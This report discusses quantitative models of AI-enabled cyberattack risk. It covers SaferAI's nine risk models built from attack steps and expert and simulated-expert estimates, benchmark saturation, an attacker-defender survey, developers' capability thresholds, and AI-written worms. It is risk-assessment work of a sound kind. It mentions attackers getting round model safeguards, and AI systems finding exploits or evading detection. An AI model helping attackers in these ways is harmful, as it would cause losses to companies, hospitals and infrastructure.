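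Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, on 50 unpublished challenges linked to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including 1 of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 40% on tasks such as avoiding detection but only 6% on exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them do more, without giving them breakthrough abilities.

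That conclusion is out of date, because models such as GPT-6 Astra have since become far better at exploiting flaws. A step that held attackers back in early 2025 may no longer do so, and researchers need to look for bottlenecks again with each new generation of models.

### Nine risk models of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) estimated all four numbers in the harm equation for nine kinds of attack. The project, led by the research organisation SaferAI, covered attacks ranging from phishing emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In between were data theft, the sale of stolen access, denial-of-service attacks, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites.

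For each kind of attack, the researchers first estimated the yearly harm without useful AI, mostly from data about the preceding two or three years. They divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or moving from one machine to another. They kept only the steps where failure would end the attack. As in the bottleneck example, they then multiplied the chances of success at each step, given that the attacker had completed the step before.

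The researchers then asked experts to estimate how AI would change each number, because no data link an AI system's test score to, for example, the number of ransomware attackers. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. For each number, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range.

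The nine experts covered only one of the nine risk models, ransomware against small companies. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the project's own account, reports that the exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight models, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

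They combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn numbers. A program picks one expert, draws a value from each of that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and records the result. After many repetitions, the results show which amounts of harm are likely and which are possible but rare.

### What the risk models estimated

With the AI of late 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine risk models, and it rose most for amateur phishing. It fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, which is surprising, since a capable attacker could ignore an unhelpful tool. The simulated experts argued that AI would mislead attackers and slow them down.

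Murray and colleagues found another cause in the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower than those in the estimates without AI. For quantities such as losses, the average depends on the whole range:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose that without AI the best guess for a victim's loss is $1 million, with a range from $100,000 to $20 million and an average of about $4 million. If a simulated expert keeps the same best guess but lowers the top of the range to $5 million, the average drops to about $1.5 million. In the risk model, AI would then appear to reduce the harm by more than 60%, even though the estimate for the typical case had not changed. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI hindered skilled attackers.

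For ransomware attacks on small companies, where human and simulated experts can be compared directly, their estimates of the chance of success at each step differed by 6% on average. But for quantities such as the number of attackers or the loss per attack, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. These quantities are multiplied together to estimate total harm, so if the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the loss per attack were each half as large, the total would be one eighth as large. If each were 70% lower, it would be about one thirty-seventh as large. This helps explain why the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts.

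No single number in the harm equation accounted for the increase in all nine risk models, and the increase was not consistently larger for skilled or unskilled attackers. The comparison between attackers adds little evidence on whether AI narrows the skill gap, because the differences between them come almost entirely from one language model's estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

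The most useful result from the human experts may be that they expected AI to shift the bottleneck in ransomware attacks on small companies. They thought attackers without AI would have more trouble gaining higher privileges on a machine than moving to other machines, but that with the AI of late 2025, moving to other machines would be harder. A defender who planned only for the old bottleneck could spend money on the wrong defenses.

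### How test scores enter, and what happens at 100%

Murray and colleagues used two tests to describe how capable an AI system was. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them, and BountyBench uses flaws from real bug bounty programmes. The experts considered five tasks of increasing difficulty from each test. For each task, they estimated, for example, an attacker's chance of getting into a small company's network with an AI system that could solve that task and all the easier ones.

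The method assumes that a system able to solve a hard task can also solve the easier ones. This is not always true. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. This may be because real flaws are more informative than puzzles, or simply because the BountyBench tasks covered a wider range of difficulty.

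Neither test involves deceiving anyone, so the estimate for amateur phishing, the closest of the nine risk models to fraud, depends on what simulated experts inferred about persuasion from hacking scores. Click rates and donation experiments would be much better evidence. Many technical steps also lack a suitable test. Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, found seven tests of exploiting flaws but none of staying hidden in a network.

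Murray and colleagues also calculated the harm if the best AI systems saturated the test, meaning they solved practically all of it. The estimates were again much higher than for the AI of late 2025. The human experts also became less certain, which is reasonable because they had never seen such a system in use.

Beyond that point, the risk model would produce the same estimate for a system that could barely solve the hardest task as for one that could also take over a defended network such as Zero Energy. Scores can approach the maximum quickly. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on one set of hacking puzzles between August and November 2025. SaferAI's researchers plan to add results from cyber ranges and incident reports. This would postpone the problem, but new tests would require new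 expert estimates.

The estimates assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, with no working safeguards, and that defenders don't improve. Both assumptions push the estimates up. Murray and colleagues could correct for safeguards by multiplying the harm by the chance that an attacker gets round them, but the effect of better defences is much harder to estimate.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

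In a 2025 paper, Potter and colleagues asked experts how AI would affect the balance between attackers and defenders. On average, respondents expected AI to favour attackers by 31.7% over the next two years, by 12.8% within five years and by 0.46% within ten. These percentages are opinions about the balance of advantage, not forecasts of how much crime will rise.

The sample was small and far from random. The researchers emailed colleagues who worked on AI and security and asked them to pass the survey on. Of the 129 people who opened it, 34 finished, and no question had more than 46 answers. People tend to forward surveys to others who think as they do, so there may be fewer independent opinions than respondents.

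The ten-year figure is best read as no prediction either way. If individual answers typically varied by 30 points, the average of 46 answers would have a margin of error of about 9 points, far larger than 0.46. The expectation that attackers would gain first has better support, because Potter and colleagues also found that AI had no measurable effect on developing and installing repairs at the time. An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need months to install an update. But the experts answered before the models of 2026 existed, so a survey today could produce different results.

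### How developers set their thresholds

AI developers rarely calculate expected harm. Most write rules that require specific safeguards once a model reaches a given level of capability. The best-known example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two levels. A news report, *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025), quotes their general definitions: a "High" model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a "Critical" one could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development.

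By contrast, the threshold reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* depends on whether a model gives a moderately skilled person "material uplift" and the ability to find valuable new flaws.

| | OpenAI's High and Critical levels | The "material uplift" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Routes to severe harm | What a moderately skilled person can do |
| Comparison needed | What attackers can already do | The same kind of person without AI |
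| Hardest judgement | Whether a route is new | Who counts as moderately skilled |

A model could cross one threshold and not the other. An agent that let an expert group attack ten times as many hospitals would amplify an existing route to harm, even if a less skilled person could not use it to find a new flaw. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, criticizes OpenAI's High level for cyberattack as vague and for requiring a model to automate work, when AI might greatly help human attackers before it could replace them. If so, testing only autonomous capability could miss a dangerous amount of uplift.

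The same commentary called the Critical level extremely high. But on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level. The company based this conclusion on its test results "in addition to expert assessments". Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described the evidence as preliminary.

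A developer therefore relies on expert judgement twice, when it writes the threshold and when it decides whether a model has crossed it. "Cannot rule out" is a much easier standard to meet than "has shown". If experts think there is a 20% chance that a model is Critical, the model meets the first standard but not the second. Using the easier standard is sensible when the danger is severe, but it means that a model's official level does not measure what criminals could do with it.

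The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to make these judgements more systematic. It suggests writing detailed attack scenarios and identifying the bottlenecks where AI would help most. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) adds that companies must weigh the benefits to defenders.

### No threshold for fraud at OpenAI

OpenAI's framework tracks three categories of danger, which are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It does not track fraud. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Fraud is an old crime, so it would probably not count as novel.

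A fraud that starts with breaking into a computer system could still count under cybersecurity. But a model that was better than any human scammer at persuading people to hand over their savings would not cross a threshold on that basis, however much money its users took. OpenAI could still ban the accounts of those users. Halstead and Righetti (2026) note in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that developers also try to manage less severe harms, including other violations of their usage policies.

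The omission is hard to justify by the size of the losses. In complaints to the FBI, losses from investment fraud are far larger than those from ransomware, although the ransomware figure is much too low. A threshold based on expected yearly harm would treat a billion dollars lost in small frauds the same as a billion lost in one attack. There may be good reasons to give the single attack more weight, such as the danger to life when a hospital closes, but a developer would have to state them.

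### Are the estimates only guesses?

One objection to all of these risk models is that multiplying guesses produces another guess, which looks more precise than it is. If each of the four numbers in the harm equation could be wrong by a factor of two, and the errors were independent, the product would typically be wrong by a factor of about four. If all four errors went in the same direction, it would be wrong by a factor of 16.

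The ratio of harm with AI to harm without it is less sensitive to errors than the dollar total. If researchers overestimate the number of attackers tenfold in both cases, the error cancels out. But this works only if experts start from the same figures, and one of the nine experts gave an estimate that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having ignored that figure.

In a discussion published with *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader named Fabien objected to multiplying the formula's four numbers as if they were independent. He argued that more people will attempt attacks if they become more profitable, and that defenders will spend more if losses rise. He expected better results from showing experts the AI system and asking them directly how much damage it would do.

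The SaferAI researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer one broad question may be imagining different attacks. They also argued that separate estimates show where the harm comes from and where experts disagree. But they conceded that their formula misses the reactions Fabien described, and that they hadn't shown their method to be more accurate than direct questions. Fabien's criticism is strongest for forecasts several years ahead, when attackers and defenders have had time to adapt. Separate estimates are more useful for deciding which step of an attack a bank or hospital should defend against first, even if the total is wrong.

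The researchers' main defence of explicit guesses is that people can check and correct them. They cite the first large study of nuclear reactor accidents, which the US nuclear regulator published in 1975 and partly disowned in 1979. Its probabilities were disputed, but it had identified seemingly minor faults as the main source of danger, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such faults. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because criminals, unlike reactor parts, change their methods when defences improve.

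Halstead and Righetti studied worms, programs that spread between computers by themselves, especially ones that destroy or lock data. They identified one bottleneck, the ability to write exploits that take over widely used software without any action by the user. Between July 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed 17 to 21 security experts and skilled forecasters in each round. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when respondents assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write such an exploit within three months.

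The survey also asked when AI would reach that level. The median expert answered 2031 and the median forecaster 2029. After Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates "now appear conservative". A vague warning that AI might one day help to write worms could not be judged too slow in this way, because it gives no date. But their view is still a judgement, though a better-informed one, because nobody has run the trial with moderately skilled hackers that would settle the question. The damage estimates are even harder to check, since they apply only if the capability becomes widely available.

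The nine risk models of cyberattack have so far been checked even less. Murray and colleagues had not compared the models with real incidents by the time of publication, and the comparison would be difficult. Insurers and incident-response firms could count successful ransomware attacks on small companies and the losses from each, but not the failed attempts. If the number of successful attacks doubled, they could not tell whether attackers had become better or had tried twice as often.
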